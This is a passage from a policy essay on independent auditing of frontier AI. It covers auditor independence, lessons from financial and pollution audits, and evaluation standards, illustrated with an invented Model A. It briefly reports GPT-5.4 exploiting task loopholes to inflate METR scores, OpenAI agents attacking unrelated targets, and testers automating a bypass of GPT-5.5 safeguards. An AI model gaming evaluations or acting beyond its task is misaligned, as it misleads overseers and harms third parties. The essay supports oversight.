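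The paper leaves out slow changes across society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because the audits it proposes are meant to address harm that can be linked directly to something a company did or failed to do.

Critics worry that audits designed around catastrophes will neglect civil rights and everyday harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but is apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) recalled that when advocates asked why the law left out discrimination against disabled people, they were told it would be too hard to measure. Audits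 of frontier models could easily leave out unfair treatment for the same reason, since it is simpler to count break-ins on simulated networks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a similar drift in AI risk management generally, away from protecting the public's rights and safety.

There is a case for covering catastrophic risks first. A California State Assembly analysis contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems, such as hiring tools, with frontier risks, which it calls speculative and remote but possibly catastrophic. The hacking risk looks less speculative after the break-ins of summer 2026, but the common harms remain.

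Brundage and colleagues can reply that their list already includes fraud and self-harm. They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. They add that readers who prefer a different scope can still accept the rest of the framework, and that other auditors should check how hospitals, employers and others use the models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also argues that outside audits make sense even if AI turns out to be a normal technology like electricity.

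This reply is convincing on fraud and self-harm but weaker on civil rights. None of the four categories names discrimination, and the comparison with the database excluded harms judged minor. A job applicant whom a biased model rejects may never learn why, so many such cases probably never reach a database. A certificate should therefore state whether the auditor looked for discrimination, so that readers don't assume the model passed a check that nobody made.

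### When a conclusion stops being valid

An audit conclusion rests on assumptions, called validity conditions, about such things as the model version, the safeguards and how customers reach the product. Brundage and colleagues say each certificate should list these conditions and define which changes are large enough to require a new examination. The certifier would keep a current record of the conditions and flag or downgrade the certificate while an auditor reviewed a material change.

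They also want auditors to check different things at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release, further training or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters, tools and settings can change any day, so software has to monitor them continuously. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) likewise argue in *The Law of Evaluation* for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests.

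Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be before it counts. If every small update reopened the audit, the auditor would never finish, but a developer that could decide for itself what was minor would have an obvious temptation. For the invented Model A, the auditor and developer could settle the question in advance with rules like these:

| Change to Model A | Effect on the conclusion | Reason |
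|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) | Void for the new version until the auditor repeats the main tests | The parameters have changed, and refusals may have weakened |
| The developer adds a tool, such as the ability to run programs | Reopened for risks that the tool could affect | The same parameters can now do more |
| The developer removes or loosens a safeguard | Void wherever the conclusion relied on that safeguard | One of its stated conditions has failed |
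| A serious incident involves the model | Suspended while the auditor investigates | The tests may have missed something |
| A new testing method draws out much stronger hacking | Reopened for hacking | The model is the same, but the old result may have been too low |
| The developer changes the colour of a button | None | The change does not affect the risk |

These rules work only if somebody notices the change. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly depends on the developer to report it. Outsiders may be able to detect altered parameters by studying a model's answers, but Brundage and colleagues say the limits of this technique are poorly understood. There has been even less research on how outsiders could detect changes to filters or standing instructions.

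### Two scope statements for Model A

Take the earlier claim that the invented Model A cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. Suppose that the auditor tested version 2.1, and that the three simulated networks (out of forty) that the model broke into all had weak defences. At AAL-1, the scope statement might read:

> Over four weeks, the auditor tested version 2.1 of Model A for its ability to break into company networks without human help. The auditor used the developer's API, with the filters on and then off, and read the developer's summary of its own tests. The auditor did not examine any other model or any other risk, including biological weapons, theft of the parameters and discrimination. The auditor did not verify the developer's statements that version 2.1 is the version on sale and that the summary is complete. This conclusion applies only to version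 2.1 with its current tools and safeguards.

At AAL-2, it might read:

> Over five months, the auditor tested whether version 2.1 of Model A and two models that the developer uses internally could break into company networks without human help. The auditor reran a sample of the developer's tests, examined logs and release records, interviewed staff in four departments, and compared the version on sale with the version tested. The auditor did not examine other risks, including biological weapons, theft of the parameters and discrimination. The auditor assumed that the samples were representative and that the developer was not trying to deceive the audit team. The auditor's conclusion applies only while the models, tools and safeguards listed in the annex stay the same.

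If the evidence turned out well for the developer, the auditor could write the following sentences at each level:

| Sentence in the report | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 2.1 broke into three of forty simulated networks, all with weak defences." | Yes | Yes |
| "The auditor found no evidence that version 2.1 can reliably break into a well-defended network without human help." | Yes | Yes |
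| "The auditor reran a sample of the developer's tests and got similar results." | No | Yes |
| "The developer followed its own release rules for version 2.1." | No | Yes |
| "The version on sale during the audit was the version tested." | No | Yes |
| "The developer has no other model that is better at hacking." | No | No |
| "The developer hid nothing from the auditor." | No | No |

At AAL-1 the auditor may have read the release rules, but has not seen enough records to know whether anyone followed them. The sentence about the version on sale probably matters most to a hospital or an insurer, because without it they can't tell whether the test results apply to the product they are using.

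## Appointing and paying an independent auditor

The scope statements for the invented Model A are useful only if the auditor would have written harsher ones had the tests gone badly. Whether an auditor is free to do so depends a good deal on who hires and pays it. Illinois leaves both to the developer, as is usual in other industries. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

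### Six ways to put pressure on an auditor

An auditor can become lenient without taking a bribe, and perhaps without noticing. The table applies the usual pressures to Model A.

| What the developer can do | How it could distort the audit of Model A | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the auditor | The developer interviews four firms and hires the one that seems least likely to push the model hard | An outside body assigns the auditor |
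| Pay the auditor | The auditor earns half its income from this client and softens a finding to keep it | A third party pays a fixed fee, and no client may provide more than a set share of the auditor's income |
| Dismiss the auditor | The developer sees a bad draft, ends the contract and starts again with another firm | A term of several years, with dismissal only for stated reasons |
| Hire the auditor's staff | The lead tester hopes for a well-paid job at the developer next year | A waiting period before anyone moves in either direction |
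| Buy advice from the auditor | The auditor helped to design the filters and now has to judge them | A ban on advising audit clients |
| Refuse future access | The auditor takes no fee but needs early access to the next model | A right of access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad report |

Brundage and colleagues recommend most of these safeguards but expect some to fit badly at first. In other professions, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An audit firm that specialises in frontier AI has so few possible clients that it might have to exceed that limit. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine, and former employees of a private company often can't sell quickly. The paper recommends barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly and requiring everyone else on the team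 to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor. The lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

Access is a particular problem in AI because developers mostly admit evaluators voluntarily. The nonprofit evaluator METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. Its public list has fifteen model evaluation reports. METR produced all twelve reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with the developer. The three it produced without company involvement cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download. Refusing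 money therefore removes only one of the six pressures. A developer that disliked a report could still make the next one much harder to write by restricting access, though none of this suggests that METR has softened a finding.

### Enron and the law that followed

Financial auditors have faced the same pressures for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after keeping much of its debt out of its accounts by placing it in affiliated partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Andersen also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees, and argues that it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both the audit fee and the consulting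 fees at risk. The two firms also had close ties because Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addresses several of these pressures. An audit firm can't sell certain other services to a listed company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal work and the design of financial computer systems. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to a colleague after five years.

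Rotating the audit partner lets someone new question old judgements, but the firm keeps the client, and the new partner has a reason not to embarrass the old one. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, wanted companies to change audit firms as well, but Duflo and colleagues record that Congress did not adopt the idea. Listed companies in the United Kingdom must change audit firms after a set period, and Koivula and Tlaie want a similar rule for AI assessors.

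The committee of directors would probably protect the public less well in AI than in accounting. Shareholders lose money when accounts are false, so directors who represent them have good reason to want an honest audit. If Model A helped someone attack a hospital, most of the victims would not own shares in its developer.

### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that inspects audit firms. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits at least 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors select some of the firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky and a few at random, and ask whether the auditor had collected enough evidence to support the opinion. Each inspection ends in a public report. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show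 significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that fell short at the six largest American firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

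In a deficient audit, the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts were not necessarily wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the deficiency rates can't be applied to all audits. Still, they are high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice, and smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 39 per cent of audits across all the firms it inspected in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, the 2025 figure was 66 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

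The sudden improvement at the Big Four has two competing explanations. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient, or that their superiors may have overruled them. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been about 14 to 17 per cent, not 8. The post puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. An audit firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to challenge the findings in private, so the board could have removed some before publication, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the law keeps the exchanges between the board and the firms confidential. The law also keeps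 criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026).

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, also describes new leadership and a smaller budget. As of September 2026 the board was still inspecting firms and publishing reports, and its chair was planning a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerages.

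Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect auditors and revoke their credentials. It might, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They propose that several governments appoint and remove its board members, that its money come from several sources, and that much of the board come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's recent history supports the first two proposals. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, but this did not protect it from cuts because the SEC approves its budget.

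### Rating shopping before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into complicated bonds. A bank could show a planned bond to several agencies, learn roughly what grade each would give, and pay only the agency whose grade it liked best, a practice called rating shopping. An agency stricter than its rivals lost the fee.

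Shopping for an auditor can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors test Model A against the same forty simulated networks and, because their methods differ, find that it breaks into two, five and eight of them. If the developer sees all three draft reports and pays for only the first, the public sees only the most favorable result, that the model broke into two networks.

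Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest rating agencies also biased their judgements. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complicated bonds more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their grades for the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

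In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required borrowers to pay them upfront. An agency could then be strict without losing that fee, though it could still lose the borrower's future business. The equivalent for AI would be to pay evaluators whatever the result, and to register each evaluation publicly before it starts so that there is a record of it even if it is abandoned.

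### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing the rules makes auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The scheme already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

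Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years, while the others went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

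- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment at a fixed fee.** A central fund paid each auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
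- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

The researchers also re-checked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors, to find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system. For smoke and dust particles, those auditors had reported 93 per cent of the factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

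Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The improvement was incomplete, since a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was over ten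 times the limit, it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off power, more than 70 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because an auditor whom nobody checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. They estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

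Gujarat later adopted part of the system. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work.

### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

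The study's most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditors quickly became more honest when the rules changed. Certificates and rotation had not achieved this in the previous thirteen years. The study also suggests that honest reports change a company's behaviour mainly when somebody acts on them. Illinois attaches no penalty to an unfavourable audit report, so a truthful audit there might have less effect than it did in Gujarat.

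Other parts of the system are harder to copy. Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body. These groups also specialise. For example, Apollo concentrates on deception by models, and the evaluator SecureBio on biological risks. If only two organisations can do a particular job, choosing between them at random offers little protection, and one of them may have a conflict of interest.

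Re-checks were fairly simple in Gujarat because the engineers could use the same equipment at the same chimney. But if two teams get different results for Model A's hacking ability, one may have been lenient or may have given the model worse tools. A bonus for agreement could then reward auditors for copying each other's methods. A safer approach would be for the second team to repeat part of the first team's work exactly, then run a few tests of its own that don't affect pay.

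A pollution auditor needs only about a day per visit, whereas an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complicated industries for this reason. They add that having few auditors in a market can encourage good work, because each has a reputation to protect, but that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

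Training more auditors would help with most of these problems. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that few people know both the technology and its governance, and that AI companies often lure them away with high pay. Miles Brundage told Kahn that audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and academics could form joint teams. His paper also proposes extra training for graduate students and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. Auditors may also need some legal protection, because a small firm could reasonably refuse to audit the most dangerous models if one lawsuit from a developer might bankrupt it. The paper proposes protecting only auditors who follow accepted practice, so that victims can still hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

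For Model A, a workable compromise might have an independent body keep a list of qualified auditors and remove any with a conflict of interest. If at least three remained, the body would draw the lead auditor by lot. Otherwise, it would choose one and publish its reasons. The auditor would serve for three years at a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the main tests. The developer could object to an auditor for a specific reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not propose a replacement.

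### Who could pay

| Who pays | Who would choose the auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Can start at once | The auditor may fear losing the client |
| A voluntary fund shared by developers | The fund | No money passes directly from client to auditor | A developer can stop contributing |
| A compulsory levy on developers | A public or independent body | No developer can opt out | Probably needs a new law |
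| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor understates a risk it covers | The policy may exclude the worst disasters |
| The state | A government agency | Can come with legal powers to inspect | Budgets and priorities change with governments |
| Charitable donors | Usually the evaluator decides what to examine | No money comes from the developer | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have interests too |

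Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed proposal for the shared fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company each year, based on total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. That would easily cover an AAL-2 audit, which starts at about $1 million, and should leave money to train new auditors. They want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. Since the Forum is an industry body, the nonprofit would need full control over who qualifies as an assessor to prevent the companies from choosing their auditors as a group.

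Insurers have done this kind of work before. After a boiler explosion killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and many other products. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents wants an accurate inspector. But a failure of a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a boiler explosion damages one factory. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurers can handle this without strong liability laws. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are already moving to exclude AI-caused harm from their policies.

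Donations pay for much of the current work on auditing. AVERI, an institute Brundage co-founded, studies audits but doesn't conduct them. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn. The full budget is about $460,000 per person per year. One donor was the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that also writes standards that auditors would check. Others were current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. Donations may remove the fear of losing a client, but donors can still have a stake in the outcome.

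Brundage and colleagues recommend no model, because so little evidence exists beyond Gujarat, but they wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A compulsory levy looks like the best option for legally required audits, provided no single government department controls the spending. Until legislators create one, a shared fund would be better than direct payment. A developer could leave the fund after a bad report, but its departure would at least be public.

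### What accreditation tests

Besides joining a register, as California will require for some audits from 2029, an auditor or certifier can seek accreditation. The two most relevant international standards are ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to organisations that certify products, processes and services. Accreditation bodies use it to check whether a certifier has competent staff, manages its conflicts of interest and handles complaints properly. The person who decides whether to certify a product must not have tested it, and the certifier may not sell its clients advice on the product. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should conduct the audit.

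These checks are useful, but neither standard includes a test of a frontier model. Two developers could hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from the same accredited certifier even if one's model breaks into three of forty simulated networks and the other's breaks into thirty. Both may deserve their certificates, which cover only procedures, such as having a written AI policy, naming the managers responsible, assessing risks and reviewing the results every year. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 could in principle certify Model A itself, once a standard for such models had been published.

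Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. Everyone accredited would have to understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics, and specialists could qualify separately in fields such as cybersecurity or biological risk. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers learn.

Some advocates of accreditation would profit from it. Desai, who wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work, runs the assessment firm Schellman. She praises a new service that combines a conventional security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. An American accountants' association offers the service jointly with the AI Underwriting Company, and both gain if customers come to expect such checks. Employees of that insurer and of UL Solutions,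 a large product-testing and certification company, helped write the Brundage paper.

Their arguments may still be right, and Desai acknowledges that neither accountants nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. But if the accreditation rules mostly reward long experience with paperwork and internal controls, large assurance firms will qualify easily, while a group of 20 people who know how to test a model for deception may not.

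## Setting evaluation standards that no developer controls

An independent auditor still needs an agreed way to test a model, because otherwise a developer could blame any bad result on the method. Governments, engineers and developers have published guidance since 2025, but most of it is voluntary, unfinished or too general to settle how an auditor should test a particular model.

### Who writes the guidance

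Much of the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks where software scores a model's answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft contains preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results.

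NIST also hopes to turn a broader draft, on testing AI in general, into an international standard. Under the plan in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST will submit the draft to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If SC 42 takes up the project, its members will agree on the final text by consensus, and NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. The draft would define terms and help organisations choose suitable methods, but NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for technical detail. An auditor could use such a standard to organise a test plan for the invented Model A, but would still have to decide how many company networks to simulate and which hacking tools to supply. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces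 a further draft, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own needs, but two auditors could follow it faithfully and produce quite different tests.

The most practical advice for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice*, finished in July 2026, builds on NIST AI 800-2 and adds more on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It does not cover how to interpret results or how to test safeguards, agents, or a model's tendency to misbehave. Model A's hacking test is outside its scope because the model acts as an agent when it tries to break into a network, though the institutes note that many of the practices also apply to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice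 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will focus particularly on agents next.

Europe's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result must not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result must hold outside the test) and reproducibility (another team repeating the work must get the same result). These requirements are sensible, but evaluators still have to find methods that meet them. In April 2026, a working group at the engineers' association IEEE approved a first version of its draft standard for scoring AI systems on qualities such as robustness, privacy and fairness.

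Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 on the conditions under which outside evaluators work. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, whom NPR names as the Forum's chair, and co-authors say that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family own shares. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses this guidance. Such rules protect evaluators' independence but don't ensure that their tests are good.

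Developers have published guidance jointly and separately. The Frontier Model Forum described its members' practices for outside assessment in 2025. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific about how to set up a test of an agent and what can distort the result. It leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, a topic the Network's document omits. Auditors therefore have few agreed methods for testing whether Model A might attack unrelated targets, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

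### Deciding what to measure

Suppose the auditor of Model A wants to test the developer's claim that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The Network advises evaluators to begin by writing down the test's purpose, a precise definition of the ability they are measuring, and anything they are leaving out. The auditor therefore has to define "well-defended" and "human help" before the model attempts anything. Model A broke into three of the forty simulated networks, and those three all had weak defences. That is reassuring only if the auditor graded the defences of all forty beforehand. Otherwise, someone could call the three weak simply because the model broke into them.

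The Network also considers it best practice to register a test in advance, which makes it much harder to change the question after seeing the results. The evaluators plan the experiments and draft the report, then have the plan and the draft reviewed and approved before they start setting up the model.

The auditor next looks for suitable tasks, perhaps starting with public benchmarks. The Network recommends reading individual test items by hand, since a benchmark's questions may measure less than its title suggests. The tasks should also vary in difficulty, because if every network were trivial or impossible to enter, the test couldn't distinguish a mediocre hacker from an excellent one. Professional security testers should attempt the same forty networks, because without a human result for comparison, a reader can't tell whether entering three is a lot.

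The hardest question is whether success on simulated networks predicts success on real ones. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can follow a method perfectly and still draw a conclusion the method cannot support. Other fields check methods separately from the people who use them. American nuclear regulators, for instance, compare computer predictions of how a reactor behaves in an accident with experimental data. A similar check for Model A might compare professional testers' performance on the simulated networks with their performance on the networks of companies that hired them to attempt a break-in.

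Such a study may not exist when the auditor needs it. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. They also want standards to require only what evaluators can already measure, and to add requirements as methods improve. This seems right, provided the certificate prominently lists the unmeasured risks. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from leaving the most worrying questions hard to test.

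### Drawing out what the model can do

Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. To elicit Model A's hacking ability, the auditor would reword the instructions and give the model better tools and more time to reason. The auditor needs to record each change, the reason for it, and its effect.

The auditor must also keep the practice tasks separate from the tasks that produce the final score. Someone who adjusts the instructions until the model does well on forty particular networks has partly fitted the instructions to those networks. The Network counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, using 70 to 80 per cent of the whole set for adjustments, and holding back the rest for the final test.

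That split works badly for a small test. With 40 networks, the auditor might explore with 3, adjust on 28, and have only 9 left for the final test. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. The auditor of Model A would do better to build 15 extra networks for practice and hold back all 40 for the final test.

The budget matters as much as the instructions. Evaluators measure it partly in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI describes a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was only a lower bound on the model's ability. A report on Model A should therefore state the budget beside the score, and whether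 a larger budget would probably have raised it.

A low success rate can also mislead. Suppose Model A breaks into a particular network once in twenty attempts, at $200 per attempt. An attacker would spend about $4,000 on average for each break-in, which a criminal gang might consider cheap. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this cost where they can measure repeated attempts. A company that wants Model A to check its defences every night, however, needs the model to succeed nearly every time. Princeton researchers, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate measurement, as they said the aviation and nuclear power industries do.

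### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve in full. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a standard harness that doesn't depend on the developer, and 99.9 per cent on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap presumably came from the harness.

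OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but the foundation that ran the test uses a score of 62.7 per cent to compare Astra with other models. Because the foundation is independent of OpenAI, readers could see both this score and a higher one, and learn what had produced each. If OpenAI had also controlled the rules of the test, it could have published only the higher score.

The lower score is useful for comparing Astra with other models under similar conditions, while 99.9 per cent is a better guide to what somebody with good software can get out of Astra. A safety audit often needs the second kind of figure, because attackers will use whatever harness works best. An auditor who insisted on a plain harness for neutrality could badly underestimate the danger.

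Developers' incentives also change with the subject of the test. A developer usually wants a high score on a puzzle benchmark and a low one on a test of dangerous abilities. If it could choose the harness each time, it would have reason to use its best software for the puzzles and something basic for the hacking. A standard should therefore fix the rule for choosing a harness before anyone knows the scores. OpenAI's own playbook offers a good basis for that rule, because it matches the harness to the claim. Applied to Model A, it would work like this:

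| Question about Model A | Harness | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| How well can it hack? | The strongest that a capable attacker could plausibly use | An estimate of its ability at the stated budget |
| Is it better at hacking than a rival model? | The same harness for both, or a fixed set chosen beforehand | A comparison, though perhaps an underestimate of both |
| Do its filters stop a skilled criminal? | One built to get around the filters, with the filters switched on | A judgement about that kind of attacker |

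The last row matters because attackers can automate their tricks. OpenAI reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of its GPT-5.5 model, then wrote software that applied the same trick to each new request, even after a block. A test in which people only typed harmful questions would have missed that the trick could be automated.

OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent, which makes sense because customers use the models that way. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing companies' models on coding. This calls for more caution, since Codex may suit OpenAI's models best. Before adopting it, an independent body should test several models with several harnesses and see whether the ranking changes.

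### Checking the score

In the network test, software can check whether Model A retrieved a file that the auditor had hidden on a protected server. Other tests need judgement, such as deciding whether an answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon. Evaluators often have another model grade the answers. The Network advises evaluators to compare that model's grades with human grades on a representative sample, and to keep the grading model's logs so others can check the grading.

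An accurate grader may still reward the wrong thing. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, by how long the task would take a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting loopholes, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR disqualified those successes. In the network test, Model A might similarly find the hidden file in a folder that the auditor had forgotten to lock. Someone has to read the logs of at least some successes and failures to notice such problems.

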